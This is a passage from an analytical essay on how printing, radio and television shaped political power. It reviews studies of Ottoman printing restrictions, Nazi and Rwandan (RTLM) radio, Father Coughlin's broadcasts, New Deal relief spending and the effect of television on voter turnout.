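A fourfold effect seems very large. The model follows the rise in British publications fairly well when the censorship rate is set to zero. However, only censorship and the number of books people could afford can reduce Italian output in the model, so its estimate for censorship may include the effects of other problems. The fall in output among Italian scholars is well documented, but how much of it the Index caused is much less certain.

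### Printing and the sultan's legitimacy

*The Political Economy of Mass Printing* (Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin, 2010) uses a model of tax revenue to explain why an Ottoman ruler would turn down a technology that could make his subjects richer. In the model, a ruler takes a share of the country's output, and he can collect a larger share when people accept his right to rule. Suppose he collects 10% of an output of 100. If printing raised output to 110 but weakened his authority so much that he could collect only 8%, his revenue would fall from 10 to 8.8, and he would do better without the press. If only some uses of printing were harmful, he would permit it and ban those uses.

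Coşgel and colleagues argue that the Ottoman sultan's legitimacy depended heavily on Islamic scholars. He appointed the chief jurist, who headed the religious hierarchy. Preachers delivered the Friday sermon in the sultan's name. A famous sixteenth-century jurist ruled that a tithe, nominally a tenth, could lawfully be as high as half the crop. The scholars' authority rested on teaching in person. A student read a text aloud to his teacher and had to show that he understood it before he could pass it on. Cheap books would have let people learn without the scholars, which would have made the scholars less useful to the sultan.

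European rulers still wanted the Church's blessing, but Coşgel and colleagues argue that these rulers had depended on it less since national kingdoms grew stronger in the late thirteenth century. Universities had also ended the monasteries' control of book production before printing arrived. Suppression was also harder in Europe because a printer could move to a neighbouring state.

Unlike general religious conservatism, the account explains why the Ottomans adopted firearms quickly and allowed some printing. The sultan's infantry began using firearms within a few decades of the Ottomans' first encounter with them in the 1380s. Guns made it easier to collect taxes and did not threaten the scholars. The authorities also let Jewish immigrants open a press in Istanbul in 1493 and Armenians open one in the 1560s, provided that they did not print in Arabic characters, the script used for Turkish.

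In 1726 the sultan gave İbrahim Müteferrika and a partner the exclusive right to print in Turkish. Coşgel and colleagues link this decision to the declining reputation of religious scholars, as a few families came to dominate the top posts, and to local notables' growing role in collecting taxes. Printing religious books remained forbidden until 1802, and a committee of scholars checked the texts. Müteferrika's press produced 17 books before he fell ill in 1743, and only 16 more appeared in the rest of the century.

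### Was there a ban?

Many histories report that Sultan Bayezid II banned printing in Arabic script in 1485 and that his son renewed the ban in 1515, on pain of death. Nobody has produced either edict, and a critic pointed out in 1916 that the Ottoman archives hold no edicts from before 1553. Coşgel and colleagues acknowledge this but believe that some severe restriction existed.

In an article whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Did Ottoman Sultans ban print?*, the historian Kathryn Schwartz argues that the surviving sources do not support the idea that sultans banned printing. She traces the claim to early modern European writers who wanted to explain why the Ottomans did not print and saw the absence of printing as a sign of inferiority. She also objects to the question itself, because it assumes that print would have transformed Ottoman society as it did Europe.

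The main remaining evidence for an earlier restriction is the statement in the 1726 permission that printing will be "unveiled like a bride and will not again be hidden". The wording suggests that something had held printing back, but it is weak evidence of a ban. Rulers also grant exclusive rights to trades that nobody has forbidden, and a printer might have wanted official protection even if he didn't legally need it.

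Without a ban, low demand becomes a more plausible explanation for how little the Ottomans printed. Historians usually put Ottoman literacy at about 2–3% even around 1800, and wages were lower than in north-western Europe. Coşgel and colleagues reply that religious texts would have sold anyway, as Bibles did in Europe. The 33 books printed in the eighteenth century are a poor test of this, because the rules excluded the titles most likely to sell. Later figures somewhat support the demand explanation. In the decade after the government founded an official newspaper press in 1831, six new presses opened and printers published 278 books, only 60 of them religious. Most of the growth was therefore in subjects that had been open to licensed printers since the 1720s.

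If there was no ban, the legitimacy argument can still explain why printing in Turkish came under such close control after 1726, and perhaps why earlier sultans did nothing to encourage it. But it no longer shows that rulers kept out a cheap medium for three centuries, because it is not clear that Muslims were trying to set up presses.

### When control worked

The Catholic cases are therefore the better guide to what rulers could do. The indexes of banned books made it harder for particular authors to publish, without making printing more expensive, and that was enough to keep many of them out of print near the censors.

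When and where censorship began seems to have mattered more than how strict the lists of banned books were. Spain had a working Inquisition before Luther wrote anything, and Protestant printing hardly began there. The Paris index came 27 years after his theses. It reduced the printing of forbidden authors in France, but no index could undo the Reformation in Protestant territory such as Saxony, where presses were already beyond the reach of Catholic officials.

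The benefits and harms of censorship also arrived at different times. Printing of forbidden authors fell within a decade of the Paris, Louvain and Venice indexes. In Blasutto and de la Croix's simulation, the gap in average log publications between an uncensored Italy and the censored one was 8.5% in 1540–1609, 22% in the next seventy years and 43% in the seventy after that. If that is roughly right, the popes and princes who introduced the indexes got most of the political benefit and died long before most of the harm to Italian scholarship appeared.

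## Radio controlled by one side: Germany and Rwanda

Radio was easier for a government to control than printing, because a country needed only a few transmitters and the state usually owned or licensed them. Germany in the early 1930s and Rwanda in 1994 are two of the best-studied cases of radio controlled by one side. Radio seems to have changed what people did in both countries, but there is much less evidence that it decided who governed.

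### From concerts to campaign speeches

German broadcasting began in 1923, when the state postal company and private investors started to set up nine regional stations. At first they carried music, plays, sport and lectures, and a 1926 regulation banned political content. In 1929 the Nazis and other right-wing parties organised a referendum against the reparations Germany owed after the First World War. The government used radio to campaign against the proposal, then aired more and more political news and speeches in its own favour. The stations began to favour the Nazis on 30 January 1933, when Hitler became chancellor and took control of them.

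Adena and colleagues documented these three periods by listing politicians' radio appearances. The table shows the appearances in each parliamentary campaign alongside the Nazi vote.

| Election | Who spoke on the radio | Nazi vote |
|---|---|---|
| May 1928 | No campaign broadcasts | 2.6% |
| September 1930 | All major parties except the Nazis and Communists | 18.3% |
| July 1932 | Government 16 times, Nazis 3 times, some other opposition parties | 37.3% |
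| November 1932 | Government 17 times, Nazis never | 33.1% |
| March 1933 | Nazis 28 times (16 of them Hitler), their coalition partner 12 times | 43.9% |

The Nazis therefore grew from a fringe group into the largest party in Germany with almost no access to radio, while their rivals had plenty. In the presidential election of spring 1932, Paul von Hindenburg, the incumbent running against Hitler, was the only candidate on the air.

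Radio reached many Germans, but far from all of them. Germany had almost 5 million radio subscriptions by the end of 1933, in a population of 65 million, and several people often listened to one set. A subscription cost 2 marks a month, about as much as a newspaper subscription or the pay for four hours of unskilled work, so poorer workers were less likely to have one.

### Measuring the effect of the broadcasts

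Adena and colleagues calculated the strength of the radio signal in each of about 950 districts from the position and power of every transmitter and the surrounding terrain. They compared it with surviving subscription records from 1931 to 1933. A stronger signal brought more subscriptions only within a middle range. Below that range reception was too poor to be worth paying for, and above it reception was already good. This relationship let them predict each district's subscription rate from its signal alone, which removes the influence of local people's interest in politics.

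Much of Germany is flat, so hills alone did not vary the signal enough for a natural experiment. Adena and colleagues also relied on distance from the transmitters, which the authorities had placed to reach as many listeners as possible. Districts with good reception were therefore more urban, and townspeople voted differently from villagers. To account for this, the researchers adjusted for population, distance to the nearest large town, religion, occupation, unemployment and votes in 1924, and compared districts only with others in the same electoral region. In a separate analysis, they followed the same districts through the three elections of 1930 to 1932, as new transmitters reached them, so that permanent differences between districts could not affect the result.

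The two methods produced similar estimates. In the 1930–1932 analysis, the Nazi vote was 1.9 percentage points lower where the predicted subscription rate was 8.2 points higher. In the comparison between districts, the Nazis gained 1.8 points less between 1928 and 1930. Between November 1932 and March 1933, by which time the broadcasts had switched to supporting the Nazis, the party gained about 1 point more.

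The reversal is the best evidence that the broadcasts caused these differences. To produce it, an unmeasured feature of districts with good reception would have had to hurt the Nazis in 1930 and help them in 1933. The effect also reverses when 1928 signal strength is used for both elections, so the expansion of the network does not explain the change.

Several other checks support the result. Signal strength did not predict how districts had voted up to 1928, before the stations carried politics. Of 120 such tests, four were significant at the 5% level, fewer than the six or so expected by chance. Support for the 1929 referendum, which the government had opposed on air, was 2 points lower where the predicted subscription rate was 8.2 points higher. The estimates for the 1932 presidential election point the same way, but only one of the four is statistically significant. The 1933 result is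 weaker than the 1930 one, and one of its two main versions is significant only at the 10% level.

### How many votes radio moved

Adena and colleagues used these estimates to calculate how the Nazis would have done without radio. In September 1930 they would have won 22.3% of the vote instead of 18.2%, close behind the largest party, the Social Democrats, on 24.5%. In March 1933 they would have won 41.0% instead of 43.9%. Radio therefore added 2.9 points, about a quarter of the Nazis' gain since November 1932, when they had controlled it for only five weeks.

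The 1933 figure measures the effect of a switch from anti-Nazi to pro-Nazi broadcasts, so some of the 2.9 points may come from the end of government speeches against the Nazis rather than from Nazi broadcasts.

The persuasion rate was 36.8% for the government's broadcasts in 1930 and 9.8% for the Nazis' in 1933. Both figures assume that four voters listened to each subscribed set, and would be higher with fewer. The 1930 rate is well above the range of about 1% to 20% in the estimates for voters that DellaVigna and Gentzkow had collected. One reason may be that the government was only asking people not to vote for extremists, which they could do by staying at home. The Nazis also had less time, and were aiming at poor workers, who were the least likely to own a radio.

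These are large effects by the standards of research on media and voting, but they do not show that a government can stop an extremist party by keeping it off the air. The government's broadcasts may have reduced the Nazi vote share by 4 percentage points in 1930, but it still rose sevenfold.

### How much power radio moved

Hitler gained control of German radio because he became chancellor, although Joseph Goebbels, his propaganda minister, claimed in August 1933 that the Nazis could not have taken power without it. The Nazis made no broadcasts during the November 1932 election campaign, and they lost votes. Hindenburg appointed Hitler chancellor almost three months later, after negotiations with the former chancellor Franz von Papen, who hoped that the arrangement would constrain the Nazis.

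He also inherited a system that his predecessors had made easier to control. In the second half of 1932 the government put the regional stations under the Interior Ministry and ordered them all to carry a daily "Government Hour". A rule had kept extremists off the air, but it protected the republic only while its opponents were out of office.

The strongest argument that radio strengthened the Nazis' hold on power concerns the election of March 1933. Their coalition partner, the conservative DNVP, won about 8% of the vote, which gave the two parties a narrow majority. Without radio they would have had about 49%, if the DNVP's share had stayed the same. A government just short of a majority might have found it harder to claim a popular mandate.

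This probably would not have stopped Hitler, because he had other means of winning. Nazis attacked Social Democrats' meetings during the campaign. After a fire at the parliament building in February, a decree suspended most civil liberties, and the police arrested Communist leaders. In late March parliament passed the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's government make laws without parliament. The act needed a two-thirds majority, which the coalition did not have even with radio, so it passed only with the votes of the Catholic Centre Party. By the summer the government had outlawed every other party.

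The violence also makes the 2.9 points harder to interpret. Comparing districts should cancel out the effect of intimidation that was equally severe everywhere. But if intimidation was worse where reception was good, for reasons that the adjustments for population and politics miss, the violence caused some of the votes credited to radio.

### Hitler's speeches

Before 1933 the Nazis' main means of mass persuasion was the rally. In 1925 several regional governments banned Hitler from speaking in public because they thought his oratory dangerous. Selb and Munzert (2018), in *Examining a Most Likely Case for Strong Campaign Effects*, collected data on his 455 public appearances between the end of Bavaria's ban in March 1927 and the election of March 1933. Total attendance was at least 4.5 million, including repeat attendance.

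Hitler chose where to speak, so the places he visited differed from those he did not. Selb and Munzert therefore estimated how likely he was to visit each of about 1,000 counties, using factors such as the size of the electorate, his earlier visits and, once he began campaigning by plane in April 1932, the distance to an airfield. They paired each county he visited with an unvisited one he had been about as likely to visit, and compared how the Nazi vote changed in the two. They left out counties next to the visited ones, in case people there had travelled to hear him.

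Hitler's speeches made a negligible difference to the Nazi vote, except in the second round of the presidential election in April 1932, which followed an unusually short campaign. IFLScience reports that the campaign lasted one month and that Hindenburg, then 84, made no public appearances. Hitler had little competition at rallies, although Hindenburg had the radio, and Hitler still lost by 53% to 37%.

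This method could miss the effect of Hitler's national reputation. Newspapers reported his speeches far beyond the counties where he gave them, and any reputation this built would have raised his vote both in places he visited and in places he didn't. The study is stronger evidence that one more rally won few extra votes than that his oratory was irrelevant to the party's rise. Other research gives more weight to mass unemployment, distrust of the established parties and weak state institutions.

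### Propaganda under the dictatorship

After March 1933, elections no longer measured opinion, so Adena and colleagues looked at actions such as joining the Nazi party. Radio reception had no measurable link with the number of people who joined in 1932, but between February and May 1933 more people joined where reception was better.

Adena and colleagues attribute 58% of these new members to radio. Their printed estimate seems to imply instead that radio raised the number of new members by 58%, which would make it responsible for about 37% of them. Either share is much larger than the effect on votes, but many people had practical reasons to join a party that had just taken over the state. The broadcasts may have increased membership as much by informing people of who had won as by changing their beliefs.

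To enlarge the radio audience, the Nazis organised the mass production of a cheap receiver, exempted more people from the subscription fee, and arranged group listening at local party branches. The share of households with a radio rose from 33% in 1934 to 65% in 1938.

For the later 1930s, Adena and colleagues compared cities by their signal strength in 1937. A signal one standard deviation stronger was associated with 21% more deportations of Jews before 1942, compared with an average of about 12 per city. The researchers treat these early deportations as a sign of local hostility, because most Gestapo cases against Jews began with denunciations by neighbours. The same difference in signal was associated with 22% more antisemitic letters to *Der Stürmer*, a Nazi newspaper, between 1935 and 1938. Signal strength had no significant effect on attacks on synagogues in November 1938, which party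 officials had largely organised.

The average effects reversed in places where antisemitism had been weak. To measure old prejudice, Adena and colleagues used attacks on Jews during the Black Death of 1348–1350, when many Christians blamed them for the plague. They looked only at the roughly 300 cities that had a Jewish community at the time. In cities without a pogrom, a signal one standard deviation stronger was associated with 28% fewer deportations and 45% fewer letters to *Der Stürmer*. They argue that listeners who knew the propaganda was false thought worse of the regime for broadcasting it. Some may then have been more willing to hide Jews, or slower to inform on them.

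In cities that had a pogrom, propaganda increased both outcomes. Adena and colleagues describe the effect there as about three times the national average or more, but they seem to be comparing the average effect with the difference in effect between cities with and without a pogrom. Their printed coefficients add up to an effect in pogrom cities close to the average.

The reversal is evidence that radio worked at least partly by persuasion. Broadcasts could also have encouraged attacks by signalling that nobody would punish them, but that signal should not make people in some cities behave better.

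The evidence for this backfire is weaker than the evidence that old prejudice made propaganda more effective. It depends on a small group of cities, and the fall in deportations is significant only at the 10% level. Adena and colleagues also measured prejudice across all the cities by the 1924 vote for an extreme nationalist party. In the least nationalist quarter, they typically found no effect of radio rather than a negative one. Propaganda probably did little to persuade unsympathetic listeners, and it may have put some of them off.

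### RTLM and the Rwandan genocide

Rwanda had a Hutu majority and a Tutsi minority of about 10%. The Rwandan Patriotic Front, a rebel army led by Tutsi refugees, invaded from Uganda in 1990 and signed a peace agreement with the Hutu president in August 1993. In April 1994 unknown attackers shot down his plane. Hutu extremists seized the government within days and began to kill Tutsis across the country. At least 500,000 Tutsis died before the rebels won the war in July.

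Radio was the only source of news for most Rwandans, because few in the countryside could read a newspaper. In July 1993, Hutu extremists with close ties to the government founded a station, Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM), which became popular through music, gossip and phone-in shows. After the coup, it called for the extermination of the Tutsis, referred to them as cockroaches, and sometimes told listeners where to find particular people. It also made clear that killers would go unpunished and that Hutus who refused to take part counted as accomplices of the enemy. That threat was credible because militias and the army killed thousands of moderate Hutus.

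Yanagizawa-Drott (2014), in *Propaganda and Conflict*, estimated how much of the violence RTLM caused. The station had a strong transmitter on a mountain in the north-west and a weak one in Kigali, the capital. He compared villages within the same commune (a district of several villages), adjusting for their altitude and their distance from the transmitter. Because Rwanda is so hilly, the remaining differences in reception depended mostly on whether a hill happened to block the signal. Villages with better reception were otherwise much like those with worse reception.

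He measured participation using prosecutions in the gacaca courts, the community courts that tried genocide suspects from the early 2000s. The courts prosecuted about 77,000 people for organised violence, mostly by local militias, and about 432,000 for killings and assaults by ordinary civilians. His data cover 1,065 of Rwanda's 1,513 villages.

In villages where RTLM's coverage was one standard deviation higher, 12–13% more people took part in the violence. Militia violence also rose when neighbouring villages within 10 kilometres had better reception, even if the village itself had none. Civilian violence did not spread in this way. Yanagizawa-Drott estimates that the station led about 51,000 people to take part nationwide, or 10% of the total, and that it accounted for 29% of militia participation, mostly through the effect on neighbouring villages.

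Prosecutions are an imperfect measure because fewer witnesses survived to accuse anyone where RTLM caused more deaths, which would make the estimate too low. Yanagizawa-Drott checked the result against a 1999–2000 household survey and found that more of the respondents' children had died in villages with better RTLM reception. Reception of Radio Rwanda, the less extreme government station, had no effect on prosecutions, so radio access alone does not explain the result.

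RTLM also had less effect in communes where more Hutus had been to primary school. This would fit the idea that rival sources weaken propaganda, because Rwanda had at least 30 independent newspapers, which people had to be literate to read. Schooling may have mattered for other reasons, though Yanagizawa-Drott adjusted for a measure of wealth.

### Did listeners become killers?

The political scientist Scott Straus interviewed 210 convicted perpetrators who had confessed. Most said radio was not the main reason they joined in. Local leaders and groups of young men had recruited them house to house. Straus also noted that the most extreme broadcasts came after most of the killing was over. He concluded that RTLM had spurred on some hard-liners and coordinated local elites, but could not account for the start of most of the violence. A post on the political science website Good Authority quotes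 his view that the broadcasts "take on significance only when situated in a broader context of violence" and points out that an estimate of the station's local effect cannot refute that view.

The two accounts are closer than they first appear. Yanagizawa-Drott attributes 90% of participation to causes other than RTLM, and militia violence spread between villages, as we would expect if a few listeners recruited many people who had not been listening. Perpetrators may also misjudge what influenced them indirectly.

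Danning (2018), in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, makes the more technical objection that being able to receive a station is not the same as listening to it. Yanagizawa-Drott had no data on who listened. The average village had reception over only about a fifth of its area, yet a third of Rwandan households owned a radio. Studies of Zambia and Kenya describe people carrying portable sets to the fields and listening in groups. Danning also cites a Rwandan militia member who spent his mornings on the roof of his shop listening to the radio, then climbed down to tell people what he had heard.

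If people in villages with poor reception heard RTLM anyway, the difference between villages would understate the station's effect and the 10% figure would be too low, unless reception also happened to be better in places that were more violent for other reasons. Danning suggests one way this could happen. The shape of the land affects both the calculated signal and whether families live on hillsides or in valleys, which might bias the comparison, though it is not clear in which direction.

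Danning also tested whether RTLM reception helps predict a village's violence. He fitted Yanagizawa-Drott's model to part of the data and used it to rank pairs of villages in the rest. The model picked the more violent village 64.4% of the time with reception included and 64.5% without it. This is weak evidence against an effect, because even if a typical difference in reception changes participation by 12%, including reception will hardly improve predictions when villages differ greatly for other reasons.

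Danning's third piece of evidence is the sociologist Hollie Nyseth Brehm's analysis of the same data by commune, which found no significant link between RTLM coverage and killing. But RTLM's main transmitter was in the north-west, where fewer Tutsis lived and the violence was less severe, so comparing communes could easily miss an effect. Comparing neighbouring villages avoids most of this problem.

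Danning himself accepts that the broadcasts probably had some effect. The estimate of 51,000 participants seems plausible as a rough figure. Yanagizawa-Drott's further estimate of about 50,000 deaths is much less certain, because it assumes deaths were proportional to prosecutions.

RTLM helped extremists who already controlled the state to recruit killers. It did not bring them to power, since they took over in a coup, and it could not keep them there once their army lost the war. Like German radio after 1933, RTLM had more effect on what a government's supporters were willing to do than on who governed.

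During the genocide, the commander of the UN peacekeepers, Roméo Dallaire, asked other countries to jam RTLM's signal. The US Department of Defense put the cost at about $4 million, and opponents argued that jamming would violate Rwanda's sovereignty and freedom of speech. State Department officials decided against it. If Yanagizawa-Drott's estimate is roughly right, silencing two transmitters before the killing began might have kept tens of thousands of people from taking part, unless the organisers had found another way to reach them.

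## Radio with many owners: the United States

Private companies owned most American radio stations, earned their money from advertising, and sold airtime to almost anyone who could pay, while in Germany whoever controlled the government decided who could speak on the radio. Both major American parties bought airtime, and so did people whom neither party wanted on the air.

Economists have closely studied two political effects of this system. Radio seems to have changed how governors distributed relief money during the Depression. It also gave a Catholic priest an audience of about 30 million, which he turned against President Franklin Roosevelt, but Roosevelt stayed in office.

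### Who could get on the air

The share of American families with a radio rose from almost none to about 40% during the 1920s, and reached about 80% by 1940. In the late 1920s, NBC and CBS linked local stations into national networks, so one speaker could reach most of the country at once. In a 1940 Gallup poll, 52% of voters named radio as their main source of information about the presidential campaign, and 38% named newspapers.

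Frequencies were scarce, so from 1927 a federal commission licensed stations. The law gave it no power to censor programmes. A station that let one candidate speak had to offer his rivals the same opportunity, but nobody else had a right to be heard. Owning a station was expensive and required a licence, but an outsider could buy an hour a week on someone else's station.

The two main parties competed on radio in the 1932 presidential election, together spending nearly $5 million, a quarter of it on national broadcasts.

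### Relief money for counties with radios

In 1930, the share of households with a radio ranged from 5% in Mississippi to 63% in New Jersey. In *Radio's Impact on Public Spending*, Strömberg (2004) used similar differences between counties to test whether politicians treated listeners better. His 1999 working paper, *Radio's Impact on New Deal Spending*, gives the argument and estimates in detail.

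The money came from the Federal Emergency Relief Administration, an early part of Roosevelt's New Deal. It distributed $3.6 billion between 1933 and 1935, and at its peak helped about 16% of Americans. Washington made grants to the states and the governors divided the money among counties, so a governor could use it to win votes.

In the model, two candidates for governor promise each county a certain amount per person. The votes that a candidate wins with an extra dollar per person in a county are roughly proportional to

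σ × t × f × u

where:

- σ is the share of people who will hear about the promise.
- t is the share who will vote.
- f measures how many are close to undecided between the candidates.
- u is how much an extra dollar matters to them, which is more in a poor county.

If 60% of people in one county will hear of a promise and 30% will in an otherwise identical county, the promise wins twice as many votes in the first. Both candidates therefore move money there. Each extra dollar matters less to residents as their county receives more, so the candidates stop when another dollar would win as many votes in either county. Strömberg gives the example of farm subsidies. A politician who promised them in the early 1920s might have won few rural votes, because many farmers had no daily newspaper and would not have heard about the promise. Ten years later, he could tell them by radio.

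In the model, both candidates make the same calculation, so they promise the same allocation. Counties with many listeners get more money, but neither candidate gains an advantage, so a medium can shift resources without changing who governs.

The data fit the model fairly well. Across roughly 3,000 counties, each additional percentage point of radio ownership was associated with about 0.62% more relief per person. Of this, 0.55% was a direct link between radio and spending. The other 0.07% came through turnout, which was higher where more people had radios, and governors also seem to have given more relief to counties with higher turnout. An 18-point increase in ownership, one standard deviation, corresponded to 11% more relief. The direct link was stronger in rural counties, and Strömberg estimates that radio raised a rural county's funds by 20% relative to an identical urban one.

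He also followed turnout in the same counties over time. Between 1920 and 1930, votes for governor rose more in counties where radio ownership grew more, which suggests that about one in ten people who got a radio started voting because of it. On that estimate, radio accounts for about 8 points of the 12-point rise in votes per head between 1920 and 1940. This national figure is much less certain than the county result because it applies a difference between counties to the whole country.

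Families chose whether to buy a radio, so the relief estimates do not come from a natural experiment. Strömberg could only compare counties within a state and adjust for unemployment, education, race, age, urban population and several indirect measures of income and wealth. The most obvious bias would make the radio effect look too small, because richer counties had more radios and needed less relief. Adjusting for income and wealth did make the result stronger. The opposite bias is harder to rule out, because a county with capable officials and active civic groups might have had more radios and also been better at getting grants.

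Even if radio did bring in the money, it may not have done so through votes. Strömberg points out that listeners might have learned from the radio which programmes they could claim from, or been moved to lobby for help. Two other findings favour his explanation that radio worked through votes. Counties with more illiterate people received about 2% less for each extra percentage point of illiteracy, even though they were generally poorer. *Press Coverage and Political Accountability* (Snyder and Strömberg, 2010) later found a similar pattern with newspapers. Members of Congress whom the local press covered less did less for their constituents, and their areas received less federal money.

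The same mechanism could also work against people. Counties with more African Americans received less relief on average, although they were poorer and had higher unemployment. The gap disappeared after Strömberg adjusted for illiteracy, turnout and radio ownership. But Southern states kept many black citizens from voting, and adjusting for turnout removes the effect of that exclusion, so the result is not evidence of fair treatment.

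### The radio priest

Charles Coughlin was a Catholic priest in Royal Oak, near Detroit, who began broadcasting his sermons in 1926. When the Depression came, he switched almost entirely to economics and politics, and blamed bankers for people's misery. CBS carried him nationally from 1930 but dropped him a year later, after he refused to tone down his attacks. He then bought time from individual stations and built his own network, which had 33 stations by 1936. Listeners helped pay for it with small donations, which came in some of the more than 10,000 letters he received each day.

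At first Coughlin supported Roosevelt, and in 1933 his slogan was "Roosevelt or Ruin". The president did not adopt his plans for banking and the currency, and by 1936 Coughlin was calling him a liar and a friend of communists. Wang classified every mention of Roosevelt in Coughlin's transcripts from 1933 and 1936 in the online appendix to *Media, Pulpit, and Populist Persuasion*. In 1933, 66% were favourable and none were hostile, while in 1936 almost 80% were hostile and none were favourable. That summer Coughlin helped found the Union Party, which ran a Republican congressman, William Lemke, for president.

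Wang (2021) estimated how much these attacks hurt Roosevelt by comparing counties where hills weakened Coughlin's signal by different amounts, much as Yanagizawa-Drott had done for radio in Rwanda. Wang left out eleven Southern states, where Coughlin had no stations and there were few Catholics to listen to him.

The table shows how outcomes differed where the signal was one standard deviation stronger. The first five rows use the 1936 signal and the last two use the 1939 signal.

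| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Roosevelt's vote, 1936 | −2.4 points |
| Republican vote for president, 1936 | +2.0 points |
| Other parties' vote for president, 1936 | +0.4 points (not significant) |
| Democratic vote for the House, 1936 | −2.3 points |
| Roosevelt's vote, 1944 | −3.4 points |
| Chance that a city had a branch of the pro-Nazi German-American Bund, 1940 | +9 points |
| War bonds bought per person, 1944 | −17% |

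Several checks support the 1936 result. The signal did not predict how counties had voted between 1920 and 1932. Most of the stations had already carried Coughlin in 1933, so he could not have picked them for their hostility to Roosevelt. Reception of network stations that did not carry him did not affect the vote. The loss was larger in the most Catholic quarter of counties, at 3.4 points.

The size of the effect is less certain. With the South included, the estimate falls to 1.4 points and is no longer statistically significant. Wang also compared neighbouring counties that would have had almost the same signal on flat ground, and found losses of 1.0 to 2.1 points.

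### How persuasive was he?

Wang used an April 1938 Gallup poll that asked people whether they had listened to Coughlin regularly before the 1936 election. A signal one standard deviation stronger raised listening by 12.1 percentage points. Dividing the 2.4-point loss by 12.1 points, and then by the 70.7% of voters who he calculates would have backed Roosevelt without Coughlin, gives a persuasion rate of 28%. This means the broadcasts turned away more than one in four listeners who would otherwise have voted for Roosevelt.

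That is above the usual range for studies of voters. In an interview for the American Economic Association's *Demagoguery on the airwaves* (2021), Wang compared it with about 11% for Fox News. The margin of error runs from about 11% to 46%, and the smallest estimate from the neighbouring counties would imply a rate of about 12%.

The 70.7% is also hard to believe. Roosevelt won 58.4% in these counties, so it implies that Coughlin lowered his vote share by 12 points. Wang got it by predicting the vote as if every county had the weakest signal in the sample, which is a large extrapolation. By a simpler calculation, if a 12.1-point rise in listening lowered Roosevelt's share by 2.4 points, then the roughly 30% of people who listened regularly lowered it by about 6. Using this smaller loss would raise the persuasion rate slightly, to about 31%.

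### Why Roosevelt stayed in office

Roosevelt carried 46 of the 48 states in 1936, so a loss of several percentage points could not have beaten him. Wang calculated that if Coughlin's signal had been one standard deviation stronger everywhere, Roosevelt would have lost only one more state, New Hampshire.

Most of the votes Roosevelt lost went to the Republicans. Coughlin had promised to leave the air if Lemke did not win nine million votes. Lemke won about 850,000, less than 2% of the total, and Coughlin went off the air for about two months before coming back. He could talk people out of supporting a president but could not move them to a new party. His listeners may have understood that a vote for a third candidate rarely helps to elect anyone in an American presidential election.

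Coughlin's rivals were also on the air, including Roosevelt, who spoke directly to the public in his "fireside chats". *Fireside Chats* (Pedemonte, 2020) found that spending on durable goods rose more after the 1935 chat in cities with more exposure to it. This is evidence that people acted on what Roosevelt told them, but not that the chats won him votes.

However, people who hear one broadcaster may not hear its rivals. In a 1939 poll, people in states where Coughlin's signal was one standard deviation stronger were 30 percentage points less likely to listen regularly to news broadcasts and 15 points less likely to read a daily newspaper regularly. Wang could match these people only to their state, so the comparison is crude, but it suggests that some listeners used Coughlin in place of other sources.

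In the same calculation for the closer 1944 election, Roosevelt loses 13 more states, and the Republican, Thomas Dewey, wins the electoral college by 316 to 215. This result assumes a stronger signal than Coughlin ever had and no response from Roosevelt's campaign. Still, it shows that an audience of this kind could have decided a close race, probably in favour of the main opposition party rather than the broadcaster's own.

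### Off the air

Coughlin became more extreme after "a humiliating defeat at the polls" (Tull 1965, *Father Coughlin & the New Deal*). In 1938 he turned openly against Jews. That November, days after Nazi mobs attacked Jewish homes, shops and synagogues across Germany, he told listeners that the persecution of Jews had come only after the persecution of Christians. Three stations in New York and Chicago demanded his next script in advance and cancelled the programme when he did not provide it, but dozens of others continued to carry him.

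The Bund figures in the table come from this later period. Wang found no significant link between Coughlin's signal and branches of the Bund's predecessor in 1934, before the antisemitic broadcasts. This makes it less likely that his stations happened to be near Nazi sympathisers.

In late 1939, a month after war began in Europe, the National Association of Broadcasters, the stations' trade body, adopted a code against selling time for programmes on controversial issues. Many people thought the rule was aimed at Coughlin. Almost no station would then sell him time, and he left the air in 1940. The government had not ordered this, but the stations depended on it for their licences, and the head of the licensing commission had warned them not to let anyone use radio for racial or religious persecution.

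Coughlin still had a weekly newspaper, *Social Justice*. After the attack on Pearl Harbor, the government used the Espionage Act of 1917 to bar the paper from the mail. The Church told him to give up politics or the priesthood, and in 1942 he went back to his parish.

Because radio had many owners, no single company could silence him. He survived losing CBS and then three big-city stations, and lost his audience only when the owners acted together. An outsider who rented airtime could stay on the air only as long as enough stations would sell it to him.

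His influence seems to have lasted longer than his broadcasts. Counties with the best reception of his broadcasts in 1936 still gave Roosevelt about three points less in 1940 and 1944. The gap shrank after Roosevelt died in 1945 and had disappeared by 1972. Such persistence is unusual, since most persuasive effects fade within months. Part of it may be due to the war, which turned some voters against Roosevelt independently of Coughlin. If those voters tended to live where his signal was strong, for reasons that Wang's adjustments miss, the estimate of his influence would wrongly include their votes.

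The broadcasters' code did not keep outsiders off American radio permanently. By the early 1960s, three right-wing preachers and commentators were each on more than a hundred stations, according to the Cato Institute. ICPSR's *Rediscovering how mid-century conservative talk radio influenced American politics* describes a study that compared voting before and after their programmes reached local stations and concluded that the broadcasts had swayed listeners' votes.

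## Television and advertising in American elections

Most American television stations, like most American radio stations, were private businesses that sold airtime to both parties. By 1960, 87% of households had a television set, and they watched it for an average of five and a half hours a day. Many people in broadcasting and politics had expected television to produce better-informed voters. In 1962 Frank Stanton, the president of CBS, called it a "new direct and sensitive link between Washington and the people". But over the next decade, Americans became much less likely to vote.

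### Lower turnout

Gentzkow (2006), in *Television and Voter Turnout*, used the uneven arrival of television as a natural experiment. The government licensed commercial television in July 1941, then banned the construction of new stations to save materials for the war. Stations multiplied after 1945, but from September 1948 to April 1952 the Federal Communications Commission issued no new licences while it worked out how to stop stations interfering with each other. As a result, some places got television more than ten years before others. Once it arrived, the share of households with a set often rose from zero to 70% in about five years.

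Large, rich cities got television first, and voting there might have been changing for other reasons. But signals travelled about 100 miles, so city stations also reached small rural counties. Newton County in Indiana had no urban population but was within range of Chicago. Gentzkow could compare counties like this with similar ones too far from a big city to get television early. He also adjusted for population, income and turnout in 1940, and allowed their effects to change over time.

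In off-year elections, which fall midway between presidential ones, television reduced turnout by about 0.2 percentage points for each year after it arrived, or 2 points a decade. In presidential years, the estimated reduction was 0.07 points a year and was not statistically significant.

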